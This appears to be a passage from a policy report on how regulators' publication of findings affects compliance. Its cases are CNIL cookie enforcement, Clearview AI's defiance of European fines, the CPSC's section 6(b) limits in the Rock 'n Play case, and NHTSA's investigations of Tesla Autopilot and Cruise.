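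The CNIL also measured cookie use on the 1,000 most visited websites in France. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share that placed more than six cookies from other companies when a user arrived fell from 24 to 12 percent, and the share that placed none rose from 20 to 29 percent. The improvement extended well beyond the companies that the CNIL fined, so the campaign probably had a general deterrent or educational effect. But it combined a deadline, advice, private orders and published fines, and the CNIL had no comparison group of similar websites that faced only some of these measures.

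In a survey reported in noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), 67.4 percent of data protection professionals said that a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said that fines on other organisations would also influence their company. If these answers are right, fines deter other companies nearly as much as they deter the company fined. However, noyb is a campaign group that brings complaints against companies and wants more fines, and the respondents were predicting how their bosses would react.

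The effect may not be large in practice, because a company that reads about a large fine can also read how rare fines are. According to the same page, only 1.3 percent of cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, with 0.10 percent in France and 0.03 percent in the Netherlands. Some of those cases were surely minor or unfounded, so the chance of a fine for a real breach is higher.

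None of these studies separates the effect of publication from the effect of the fine, because their data contain almost no fines that stayed secret. A test would be most feasible in France, where the CNIL knows the names of the companies it fined under the simplified procedure and could compare their later conduct with that of companies it fined publicly. This comparison would be imperfect, because the CNIL uses the simplified procedure for easier and less serious cases.

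### Clearview AI and the limits of reputational pressure

Extensive publicity barely changed Clearview AI's conduct. The American company copies photographs of people from websites and social networks without asking them, and sells police forces a facial recognition search of the collection. An officer uploads a picture of a face, and the software returns matching photographs with links to where they appeared. After the *New York Times* described the company in January 2020, several European authorities investigated it and named it in their published findings.

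| Authority | Finding published | Fine | What Clearview did |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | October 2022 | 20 million euros | Sent no proof that it had complied |
| Italy | March 2022 | 20 million euros | Denied that the GDPR applied to it |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | 7.5 million pounds | Appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | 20 million euros | Continued to collect photographs |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | 30.5 million euros | Called the decision unenforceable |

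Each further step the French regulator, the CNIL, took against Clearview achieved little. In December 2021 it published a formal order that gave the company two months to stop collecting photographs of people in France and delete those it held. Clearview did not respond. The CNIL then fined it 20 million euros, the maximum, and threatened to add 100,000 euros for each day of further delay. Clearview sent the CNIL nothing, and in May 2023 the regulator announced that the company owed another 5.2 million euros for 52 days of delay.

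Italy's authority, which temporarily blocked ChatGPT a year later, ordered Clearview to delete Italians' data and appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in Italy or the EU and that the GDPR did not cover it. More than two years later, it gave much the same answer to the Dutch authority, which noted that Clearview had not changed its conduct after the earlier fines. Over the same period, its collection grew from about 3 billion photographs to more than 30 billion.

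Clearview fought only the British fine in court. In October 2023 a tribunal annulled it, ruling that Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, whose work UK data protection law did not cover. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. Clearview had a reason to contest this fine, because British courts could have set a precedent on whether such laws apply to companies like it. It did not object to the Dutch fine, and so lost its right to appeal.

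The compliance inequality, c < p(F + qR), helps explain why. Clearview is open about how it collects photographs, so p is close to 1, and the authorities published everything, so q is 1. But an authority in Paris or Rome can't easily collect a fine from a company with no office, bank account or staff in Europe, so in practice F is close to zero.

R is small too. The people in the photographs are not Clearview's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Its customers are mostly American police forces, which want to identify suspects and may care little that a Greek regulator objects to the method. A published decision that describes a searchable collection of 30 billion photographs might interest some of them. Clearview is also not a household name, and in its early years it had no publicly traded shares for investors to sell. Compliance would be expensive. Clearview has argued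 that it can't tell from a photograph where a person lives, so removing Europeans would mean removing a large part of the collection.

Pressure worked better on organisations that the authorities could reach. In February 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview's software and ordered them to train their staff. By the time of the Dutch fine, Clearview said it had no customers in the EU. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect heavy fines for using the service. These measures reduced European police use of Clearview, but Europeans' faces remained in its collection.

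Clearview made larger concessions in the United States, where it has assets and customers. In May 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed to stop selling access to its collection to most private companies nationwide, and to any state or local agency in Illinois for five years. The settlement followed years of bad publicity, but it was also enforceable in court.

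European regulators and campaigners have since looked for people at Clearview against whom they can enforce the law. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

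## The US law that restricts what the product safety regulator can say

US law limited what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) could tell parents about the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held babies at an angle. Its maker, Fisher-Price, a baby products company owned by Mattel, answered the agency's letters within days, unlike Clearview AI, which European authorities could not make comply even after publishing everything they found. In February 2018, CPSC staff counted 17 infant deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play, but the agency did not warn the public about it by name until April 2019.

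The restriction is section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the statute that created the agency. Trade associations say section 6(b) protects companies from false alarms and encourages them to report hazards early. Consumer groups say it delays warnings and want Congress to repeal it.

### What the CPSC must do before it names a company

The CPSC covers thousands of household products, from lawn mowers to strollers. At least 15 days before publishing information that would let readers easily identify a manufacturer, it normally has to send the company a summary and give it a chance to comment. If the company asks, the CPSC has to include its comments. The law, in the U.S. Code under *Public disclosure of information*, also requires the agency to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the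 purposes of the act.

A company that disputes a document's accuracy gets at least five days' further notice before the CPSC publishes it. In that time, the company can ask a federal court to block the release. The judge may do so if the agency failed to take the reasonable steps the law requires, so the CPSC does not have to prove the information is true. If the agency asks for a fast decision, the court must rule within 30 days. When the notice periods and the court case run one after another, a company can delay a warning for about 50 days even if it loses.

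The law is stricter about hazard reports that companies file themselves. A company has to tell the CPSC when it learns that a product may have a dangerous defect. The agency can't publish that report unless it has filed a formal complaint about the product, accepted a written settlement such as a recall plan, obtained the company's consent, or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure at short notice. Congress added the last option in 2008.

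The same amendments cut the basic notice period from 30 days to 15 and widened an exemption that applies when the CPSC has reasonable cause to believe a product breaks a safety rule. The agency can also speak more freely about a product once it has sued over an imminent hazard or begun a formal hearing. If the agency publishes inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product or company, it must issue a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original release.

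Consumer groups once hoped to avoid these steps by filing freedom of information requests. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *GTE Sylvania, Inc. v. Consumers Union* (1980), the CPSC collected accident reports from television manufacturers in the 1970s, and *Consumer Reports* publisher Consumers Union and a health research group at the advocacy organisation Public Citizen asked for copies. The manufacturers sued. The CPSC argued that section 6(b) did not apply when it was only answering a request, and two appeal courts reached opposite conclusions. In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania, Inc.* (1980), the Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers, so a parent's request for records about a named crib triggers the same process as a press release.

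| What the CPSC wants to publish | What it has to do first |
|---|---|
| A warning about a type of product, with no maker identifiable | Follow its procedures for accuracy |
| Its own warning about a named product | Give 15 days' notice and check accuracy and fairness |
| A hazard report that the company filed | The same, and meet one of the four conditions |
| Information on a product that appears to break a safety rule | No notice to the company |
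| A consumer's complaint in the public database | Send it to the company, which can object |

### What the CPSC knew about the Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play for overnight sleep in October 2009, although paediatricians advised that babies should sleep flat. Before the launch, the company had consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician, according to *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform based on thousands of company documents.

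In 2010 the CPSC proposed a mandatory standard that would have limited the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees, while the Rock 'n Play's angle was 30. Fisher-Price asked for a change, and the agency left inclined sleepers out of the standard. In 2015 a committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer issued a voluntary standard with a limit of 30 degrees. The exclusion also affected what the CPSC could later say, because the agency could have named the sleeper publicly without first notifying Fisher-Price if it had broken a mandatory standard.

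On February 6, 2018, the CPSC wrote privately to Fisher-Price about 15 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play between September 2011 and January 2018. The company replied ten days later that one of the deaths involved a different product and that none of the evidence showed the Rock 'n Play was defective. The same day, a CPSC official wrote to a colleague, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this," after seeing the number of deaths in a draft briefing.

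In April, Fisher-Price presented an analysis by Exponent, a consulting firm, that put the risk of death in a Rock 'n Play below the risk in a crib or bassinet. CPSC staff rejected the comparison. Families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand, so sales figures understate how many babies sleep in them, which makes the calculated death rate for cribs too high.

On May 31 the agency published *Caregivers Urged to Use Restraints with Inclined Sleep Products* (2018). The alert mentioned infant deaths but gave no number and named neither the Rock 'n Play nor Fisher-Price. It told parents to use the straps and to stop using the products once a baby could roll over. Parents who owned a Rock 'n Play could not tell whether the warning concerned their sleeper. In a joint letter to the CPSC's chairman, published by Consumer Reports, consumer groups complained that the alert put the burden on parents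 and did not identify the products.

The advice may also have reassured parents too much. The CPSC later paid $248,000 for a study led by Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. In September 2019, her team concluded that none of the inclined products it had tested was safe for infant sleep. It found that a baby who rolls over on an incline tires faster and may be unable to move into a position to breathe. Nobody at the agency or the company had studied the question before 2018.

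| Date | Who counted | Deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play |
|---|---|---|
| February 6, 2018 | CPSC, privately | 15 |
| February 16, 2018 | Fisher-Price, privately | 14 |
| February 16, 2018 | CPSC staff, privately | 17 |
| April 2019 | *Consumer Reports* | At least 29 |
| April 5, 2019 | CPSC public warning | 10, all from rolling over since 2015 |
| April 12, 2019 | Recall announcement | Over 30 |
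| January 2023 | CPSC | About 100 |

### An accidental release and a recall

The product's name became public because of a clerical mistake. The CPSC's information clearinghouse answers requests for injury data, and its staff are supposed to remove manufacturers' names. In early 2019 they sent *Consumer Reports* a file with the names left in. The magazine refused to destroy the data, and on April 1 it asked the agency to comment on a story.

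That day the CPSC told Fisher-Price that it would issue a warning about the Rock 'n Play and gave the company 24 hours to comment instead of 15 days. On April 4 Fisher-Price offered a recall in which it would stop selling the sleeper and send existing owners a new warning label. The CPSC insisted on negotiating refunds. It published its warning on April 5, and on April 12 it announced the recall of all 4.7 million sleepers.

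The agreement didn't settle whether the sleeper was defective. Fisher-Price admitted nothing and wanted the CPSC to emphasise that it had found no substantial hazard, but the agency refused. The best-known case under section 6(b) therefore ended in a recall without an enforcement finding.

Other manufacturers reacted quickly. *Consumer Reports* soon linked sleepers made by Kids II to four deaths, and Kids II recalled them on April 26. Dorel recalled its sleepers on July 31 and told the House committee that it knew of no deaths in them. Dorel's recall looks like general deterrence, although the company may also have expected the CPSC to act against every inclined sleeper.

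Politicians and officials spent the following year investigating the leak. Some suspected it was deliberate, but the commissioners voted 3–2 against asking for an FBI or Justice Department inquiry, according to ISHN's *Safety agency probes data breach amid complaints about muzzling of hazard information*. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff interviewed the employees responsible and, in *CPSC Section 6(b) Data Handling* (2019), blamed poor training and management. They counted 29 recipients of the files, which covered about 10,900 manufacturers and included the street addresses, ages and genders of about 30,000 consumers.

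The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020) found a much larger breach, with 556 recipients and 1,725 emails from 2010 to 2019. It found no evidence that anyone had leaked on purpose. Staff had been breaking the secrecy rule by accident for years, while the agency followed it in its public warnings. The CPSC has since sent such requests through its freedom of information office, where staff verify each release in two steps, according to its *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure*.

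### How much of the delay the law explains

The House committee blamed section 6(b) for much of the delay. Its staff wrote that the CPSC could not have released information about the deaths without costly litigation or administrative proceedings, and that without the leak, the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021. Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, had told Congress in 2019, "People die because of Section 6(b)." The staff recommended repealing the section and creating a public database of serious injuries and deaths by manufacturer and product.

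The committee's legal claim is too strong. Since 2008 the CPSC had been able to publish a company's hazard reports by finding that public health and safety required it. In April 2019 the agency cited the danger to infants as its reason for cutting the notice period to a day. It could have tried to do the same in February 2018, when it already knew of 17 deaths.

The CPSC's staff hesitated partly because they lacked evidence. Babies also die in cribs, and some of the dead infants had soft bedding or medical conditions, so the agency decided it needed a study to determine whether the incline caused the deaths. Its compliance director told the committee that preliminary results from Mannen's study, reports of more deaths, and the data release prompted the warning. The first two might have led to a warning within months even without the data release, though the committee found no sign in the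 documents that either side was planning a recall.

Section 6(b) better explains why the 2018 alert was so vague. The CPSC thought the deaths were serious enough to warn parents about a whole category of products. A warning that named the sleeper would have been more useful, but it would have required a fairness review, a notice to Fisher-Price and perhaps a lawsuit. A general alert required none of these.

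### SaferProducts.gov and Company Doe

Congress had already created one exception for consumers. The 2008 amendments ordered the CPSC to build a searchable public database of complaints, and Section 6(b) does not cover the complaints published there. The database opened as SaferProducts.gov in March 2011, and by late 2012 people had filed more than 11,500 complaints, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2012). The CPSC sends each complaint to the manufacturer and publishes it unless the company shows that it is materially inaccurate or contains confidential information.

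These reports are consumers' allegations, not enforcement findings, and the law restricts their publication less than that of the agency's own conclusions. For example, according to the CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023), the agency may announce that the database has received 15 reports of harm about one manufacturer's lamp. If the announcement also tells people to stop using the lamp, the CPSC has to give the company notice and time to comment, so readers get the unchecked complaints sooner than the regulator's judgement of them.

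The first reported lawsuit over the database began in October 2011, when a company sued in a federal court in Maryland to keep out a report attributing an infant's death to its product. The company also asked the judge to seal the case and let it appear as "Company Doe". The court heard the case without public knowledge for nine months. In July 2012 Judge Alexander Williams ruled for the company, finding that the report did not link its product to the harm, and he also granted its requests for secrecy.

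The public version of the 73-page decision appeared that October with large parts blacked out. In one sentence, the judge wrote that the report did not indicate how one blacked-out item was connected to another, according to Public Citizen's *Federal appeals court orders records in the “Company Doe” case unsealed*. The CPSC dropped its appeal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Appeals Court Hears Argument Regarding Sealing of 'Company Doe' Challenge* (2013). Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and Consumers Union continued theirs, although they had not been parties to the case.

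They won in April 2014, when the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held in *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014) that the sealing violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records. The court said possible damage to a company's reputation was not enough to justify sealing them. It also held that the judge should not have allowed the pseudonym, as Mintz's *4th Circuit Unmasks Company Doe Unseals Entire Record in CPSC Database Case* (2014) reports. Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers, then identified itself as Company Doe, according to Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret*.

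The appeal concerned only the secrecy, so the order that kept the report out of the database stood. Ergobaby had a fair complaint about the outcome, since it had persuaded a judge that the allegation was unsupported, but court records and the press then linked its name to the allegation anyway. But when proceedings are sealed, nobody outside the case can judge whether a manufacturer has suppressed a false report or a true one. Since the ruling, a company that sues to block a report risks far more attention than it would get from one database entry among thousands. That risk should discourage weak lawsuits and probably some strong ones.

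### Does confidentiality bring in reports?

The Senate committee's staff described section 6(b) as a way to encourage manufacturers to share safety information without fear of a public backlash. The reasoning is sound but limited. Suppose a company learns of an injury but doesn't think its product is defective, and publicity linking the two would cost it $30 million. If the CPSC published every report, filing one would cost the company $30 million. Suppose also that if the company stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the hazard comes to light anyway, bringing the same publicity and a $15 million penalty, the maximum that the Senate staff give for a series of related violations. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × ($30 million + $15 million) = $4.5 million, so the company stays silent.

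Now suppose confidentiality lowers the chance that the report becomes public to 10 percent. Filing then costs an expected 3 million dollars, so the company files. To get the same result with full publication, Congress would have to raise the penalty above 270 million dollars, or the CPSC would have to discover more than two thirds of the hazards that companies hide.

But the protection does little for a company that expects its report to end in a recall, because the CPSC announces recalls. It matters most to companies that hope to persuade the agency that nothing is wrong, as Fisher-Price did for 14 months. The argument also applies only to what companies report about themselves. Section 6(b) restricts what the CPSC can publish from other sources too, such as its own investigations, and keeping that information private gives manufacturers no reason to report.

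Nobody knows how many reports companies would have filed under a different law, but confidentiality does not bring in every report. In 2026 Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay a civil penalty for failing to immediately report a fall hazard with its treadmills, according to the CPSC's website. The 2019 leak could offer a better test of whether publicity discourages reporting. That April the agency began writing to the 10,900 manufacturers in the files, in effect telling them that their information had not stayed confidential. If publicity does discourage reporting, these companies should have filed fewer hazard reports afterwards than manufacturers that received no letter. The comparison would be rough, because news of the leak also reached the other manufacturers.

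Publicity also prompts other people to send in reports. When the CPSC announced the Rock 'n Play recall in April 2019, it knew of just over 30 deaths. *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023) records about 70 more reported since then, at least eight of which happened after the recall. Up to 62 had probably happened before the recall without the agency hearing of them. Parents and doctors may not have connected a death with the sleeper until they learned of others, much as workers sent OSHA more tips after a press release. Fisher-Price says it could not confirm the circumstances or the product in some cases, but the agency may have been unaware of most of the deaths while it was keeping the manufacturer's reports private.

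The evidence on accuracy supports giving companies some notice. Fisher-Price told the CPSC that one of the 15 deaths involved another product, and a judge agreed with Ergobaby that the report about its carrier was unsupported. But neither example shows that companies need 15 days, and Fisher-Price returned its corrections to the April 2019 warning within three.

The CPSC and Fisher-Price discussed the deaths privately for 14 months without a recall, but the company offered one three days after *Consumer Reports* contacted the agency. Mannen's early results arrived at about the same time, so the recall can't be credited to publicity alone. The recall reached only some owners. A survey of 376 licensed childcare facilities, published a year later, found that one in ten of those caring for babies under one still used inclined sleepers. In *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount*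 (2023), a CPSC commissioner blamed the later deaths on a refund offer that was too small and too hard to claim.

### Warnings without the company's consent

The CPSC has since named products whose makers would not agree to a recall. It told parents to stop using Summer Infant's SwaddleMe By Your Bed Sleeper, and said in the announcement that it had not reached an agreement with the company and would keep pressing for a recall. Summer Infant later recalled the sleeper and offered refunds or vouchers, with no injuries reported. The warning left the company with much less to gain by refusing a recall, since parents had already heard that the product was unsafe.

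The agency can more easily name products that break a mandatory standard. The CPSC (2026) told consumers to stop using Pvauert infant walkers because they violated the federal standard for walkers, and the law requires no advance notice in such cases. The exemption is little help with a new kind of product that no standard covers yet, as was true of the Rock 'n Play for all ten years it was on sale. The agency then has to gather evidence of harm and go through the manufacturer before it can name the product.

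The CPSC has tried and failed to loosen its own regulation. In February 2014 it proposed to exempt already public information and remove steps the statute did not require, while keeping the protection for companies' hazard reports. Seven consumer groups supported the changes but wanted more. Trade associations and one company objected that the agency would release misleading information and that some changes could discourage cooperation. The CPSC revised the proposal in February 2023 and received more than 100 comments, about 85 from individuals.

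The CPSC then took no further action until August 2025, when the commissioners voted unanimously to withdraw both versions. President Trump had removed the three Democratic members that May. In *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), the agency said it had developed other ways to warn the public and did not view section 6(b) as a bar to disclosure. The Summer Infant warning supports that view. But the statute still lets a manufacturer demand notice and go to court, and the CPSC still decides case by case whether a warning is worth the notice process and a possible lawsuit. The US vehicle safety regulator can publish what it knows about a named model without asking the manufacturer first.

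The agency still publishes both kinds of announcement. On September 10, 2026, the CPSC (2026) posted a batch of recalls made in cooperation with the companies, along with its product safety warnings.

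## Vehicle recalls and self-driving software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, can name a carmaker on the day it opens an investigation, without the notice period that section 6(b) gives makers of household products. Several of its recent cases concern software that drives a car or helps a person drive. These cases are the closest precedent for enforcement against AI developers, because the fault lies in how a system behaves and the company can change that behaviour in every vehicle with an update.

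### What NHTSA makes public

In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding through school zones, and supplied three links to videos. Sixteen days later the agency opened a file, which is public along with the petition. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) names Tesla, lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles under the allegation and records no crashes.

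| Record | Who writes it | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Usually a vehicle owner | An unverified account of a problem |
| Opening summary | NHTSA | The company, the models and the suspected defect |
| Closing summary | NHTSA | Why the agency ended the case |
| Defect report | The manufacturer | The defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy |
| Quarterly report | The manufacturer | How many vehicles have had the remedy |

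NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers nearly always file one themselves, often after the agency has investigated. Owners can then look up their car by its identification number on NHTSA's *Recalls* page.

When a regulator announces that it has closed an investigation, the announcement helps the company less than news of the opening hurt it. CBT News reported in *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* that NHTSA ended an inquiry in 2026 into a Tesla feature that lets owners summon a parked car. The agency cited few and minor incidents. But it added that closing the case did not mean it had found no defect, according to Electrek, a news site about electric cars.

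### Whether carmakers learn from recalls

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from involuntary ones, partly because they responded to involuntary recalls more superficially. The study covered recalls of passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999, and measured learning as a fall in a carmaker's later involuntary recalls. It tested two competing predictions. A company that recalls cars by choice may study the fault more carefully than one acting under orders, which may get defensive and do the minimum. Alternatively, an order may push a complacent company to improve.

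Comparing voluntary recalls with forced ones has weaknesses. Companies that recall cars voluntarily may be better run to begin with, and a regulator that has just forced a recall may watch that company more closely and force another. The two kinds are also hard to separate, because many "voluntary" recalls follow months of pressure.

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) studied the size of recalls using 459 observations, each covering one make in one year, from 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011. Makes had fewer injuries and recalls after larger recalls, and better reliability explained part of the improvement. Reliability improved more at companies whose models shared more components, and less at brands that already had high quality. Large recalls often mark an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway.

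News coverage seems to affect recalls mainly when managers can choose whether to issue them. Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that it affected voluntary recalls for severe defects, but not involuntary recalls or voluntary recalls for minor defects. The effect was weaker for carmakers whose products the media rated well.

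### Waiting for another company to go first

NHTSA publishes every recall, so none of these studies can compare public recalls with secret ones. But companies have some control over when they announce. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Wowak and colleagues found that one carmaker's recall tends to set off others. According to FenderBender's *Study*, they examined 3,117 recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73 percent occurred in clusters. The average cluster lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls. The company that led a cluster suffered a share price penalty 67 percent larger than that of the companies that followed.

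Those averages imply about 300 clusters covering some 58 percent of the 48 years, so carmakers announced recalls only about twice as often inside clusters as outside them.

The difference in shareholder losses still gives a company a reason to wait. If a company would lose its shareholders 100 million dollars by issuing a recall as a follower, it would lose them 167 million as a leader. Waiting saves 67 million, minus whatever the company expects to pay for extra accidents while it waits.

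Recalls may also cluster for reasons other than hiding. Carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, so one faulty component can cause several recalls. Investors who hear about the first recall may immediately lower their valuations of the supplier's other customers, so those companies' share prices would fall less when they announce their own recalls. The first recall may also prompt rivals to check their own cars. In that case clustering would lead to earlier repairs, much as Dorel recalled its inclined sleepers after its competitors had.

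A regulator can reduce the reward for waiting by releasing each finding a fixed number of days after deciding it. If it publishes findings in batches, each one attracts less attention, which is what companies want. Kaitlin Wowak, a co-author of the study, proposed another remedy on the website of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. The FDA requires companies to report when they first became aware of a defect, but NHTSA does not require this of carmakers. Publishing that date would let outsiders calculate how long a company had waited.

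### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, adjusts the car's speed to traffic and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. After a series of crashes, some into parked emergency vehicles, NHTSA investigated for more than two years. It began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall of about two million vehicles on December 12. The agency published its main findings the following April, after Tesla had agreed to the recall.

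NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023. The agency set aside 377, for example because another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in these crashes. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of those, it was visible for at least five seconds, enough time for a car at motorway speed to travel about 150 metres.

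Drivers in those crashes had met Tesla's own requirements for paying attention, so NHTSA blamed the design. It found that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers for pairing a capable system with weak checks on the driver. When a driver nudged the steering wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while competitors' systems resumed after a correction. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* calls the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do.

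Tesla's remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings, checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and near traffic lights, and suspended drivers for a week after repeated warnings. It also let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, which made it clearer when the steering had switched off.

On the day NHTSA published its findings, it opened a second inquiry to check whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) covers 2,031,220 vehicles. The agency had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update, and these were of the same types as the earlier crashes, in almost the same proportions.

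| Type of crash | Before the recall | Share | With the update | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of car hit something in its path | 211 | 45% | 9 | 45% |
| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 31% | 6 | 30% |
| Driver switched off steering by accident | 111 | 24% | 5 | 25% |

Twenty crashes are too few to prove much, and the proportions don't show how often cars crashed. Twenty in about four months is about five a month, far below the roughly 17 a month that NHTSA had counted in the last year of its review, but the count was preliminary, cars received the update gradually and crash reports often arrive late. The agency therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would let it calculate a crash rate.

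Other evidence was less favourable to Tesla. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that the agency's test centre had covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Existing owners had to turn on the single-pull option in a menu, and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also sent separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, problems that NHTSA had raised with it, but had left them out of the recall. A company that fixes a defect outside a recall avoids creating a public record of the defect.

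By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the vehicles, nearly 99 percent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls of physical products rarely approach that rate. However, the rate only measures installations, so a car counts as remedied even if the update is ineffective.

Tesla's newer system, sold as Full Self-Driving, raises a similar problem. Electrek reported that NHTSA has upgraded an inquiry into whether the system fails to warn drivers when glare or fog blinds its cameras. The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles.

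### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff showed officials a video at meetings the next day but did not describe the dragging. A law firm Cruise later hired found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video and that many employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

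On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and publicly accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Within weeks Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

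Cruise paid only about 2.1 million dollars in fines: 112,500 to another California regulator, 1.5 million to NHTSA, and 500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, and it lost them partly because of what it told regulators about a crash that another driver had started. General Motors also cited the expense of running robotaxis and growing competition, so the scandal doesn't fully explain the closure.

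The recall corrected one manoeuvre but could not address Cruise's withholding of facts. NHTSA dealt with that separately in a 2024 settlement that required Cruise to improve its reporting and regularly supply information about its mileage and software changes. The case also shows that regulators can put little trust in a company's written account unless they can check it against the video and the vehicle's data.

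### Crash reports with the story blacked out

Cruise had to file its reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order covers driver assistance systems such as Autopilot, which need a person to watch the road at all times, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions. Named companies have to report certain crashes if either kind of system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA publishes the reports as monthly data files (*Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*). These reports supplied 510 of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot review, and MPR News (2025) reported that they helped regulators build the case for the recall.

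The figures can't be used to rank companies by safety. NHTSA does not collect the number of vehicles or miles driven, and a company whose cars report crashes automatically will file more reports than one that waits for customers to complain. Tesla's executives call the requirement unfair for this reason, according to MPR News. They have a point, but Tesla's own data have gaps because its cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

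NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report the rest monthly. They have to report minor crashes involving automated systems only if property damage exceeds a threshold. They also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed, a change Consumer Reports objected to in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. A fall in reported crashes after June 16 may therefore reflect the new rule.

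Companies may ask NHTSA to treat three parts of each crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was where the system is meant to operate, and the narrative of what happened. The agency withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Almost every carmaker publishes its narratives, but Tesla has redacted 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance narratives, according to a September 2026 analysis by Electrek. Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, so most of the public reports don't describe what happened.

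The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing information. Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well its hardware and software worked, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla cries competitive harm over self-driving crash data disclosure*. In spring 2026 a federal judge accepted this argument for the narratives and version numbers. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown what harm would come from revealing whether the cars were within their operating area, Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

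Weeks later Tesla published the narratives of all 17 crashes from its robotaxi service in Austin, after withholding them for most of a year. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while it was stopped. In eight more, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a fence, a chain or a parked truck, and a remote operator had taken over in two of those. The last involved a dog. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most were not the software's fault, though the narratives are more evenly split. Customers and critics could not have learned this from the total alone, and by withholding the narratives Tesla had hidden evidence in its favor as well as evidence against it.

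Tesla has continued to publish narratives of robotaxi crashes, but not of crashes involving driver assistance. One robotaxi narrative describes a car hitting a pothole at 29 mph in Dallas in September 2026 (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). That month, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons Tesla had redacted.

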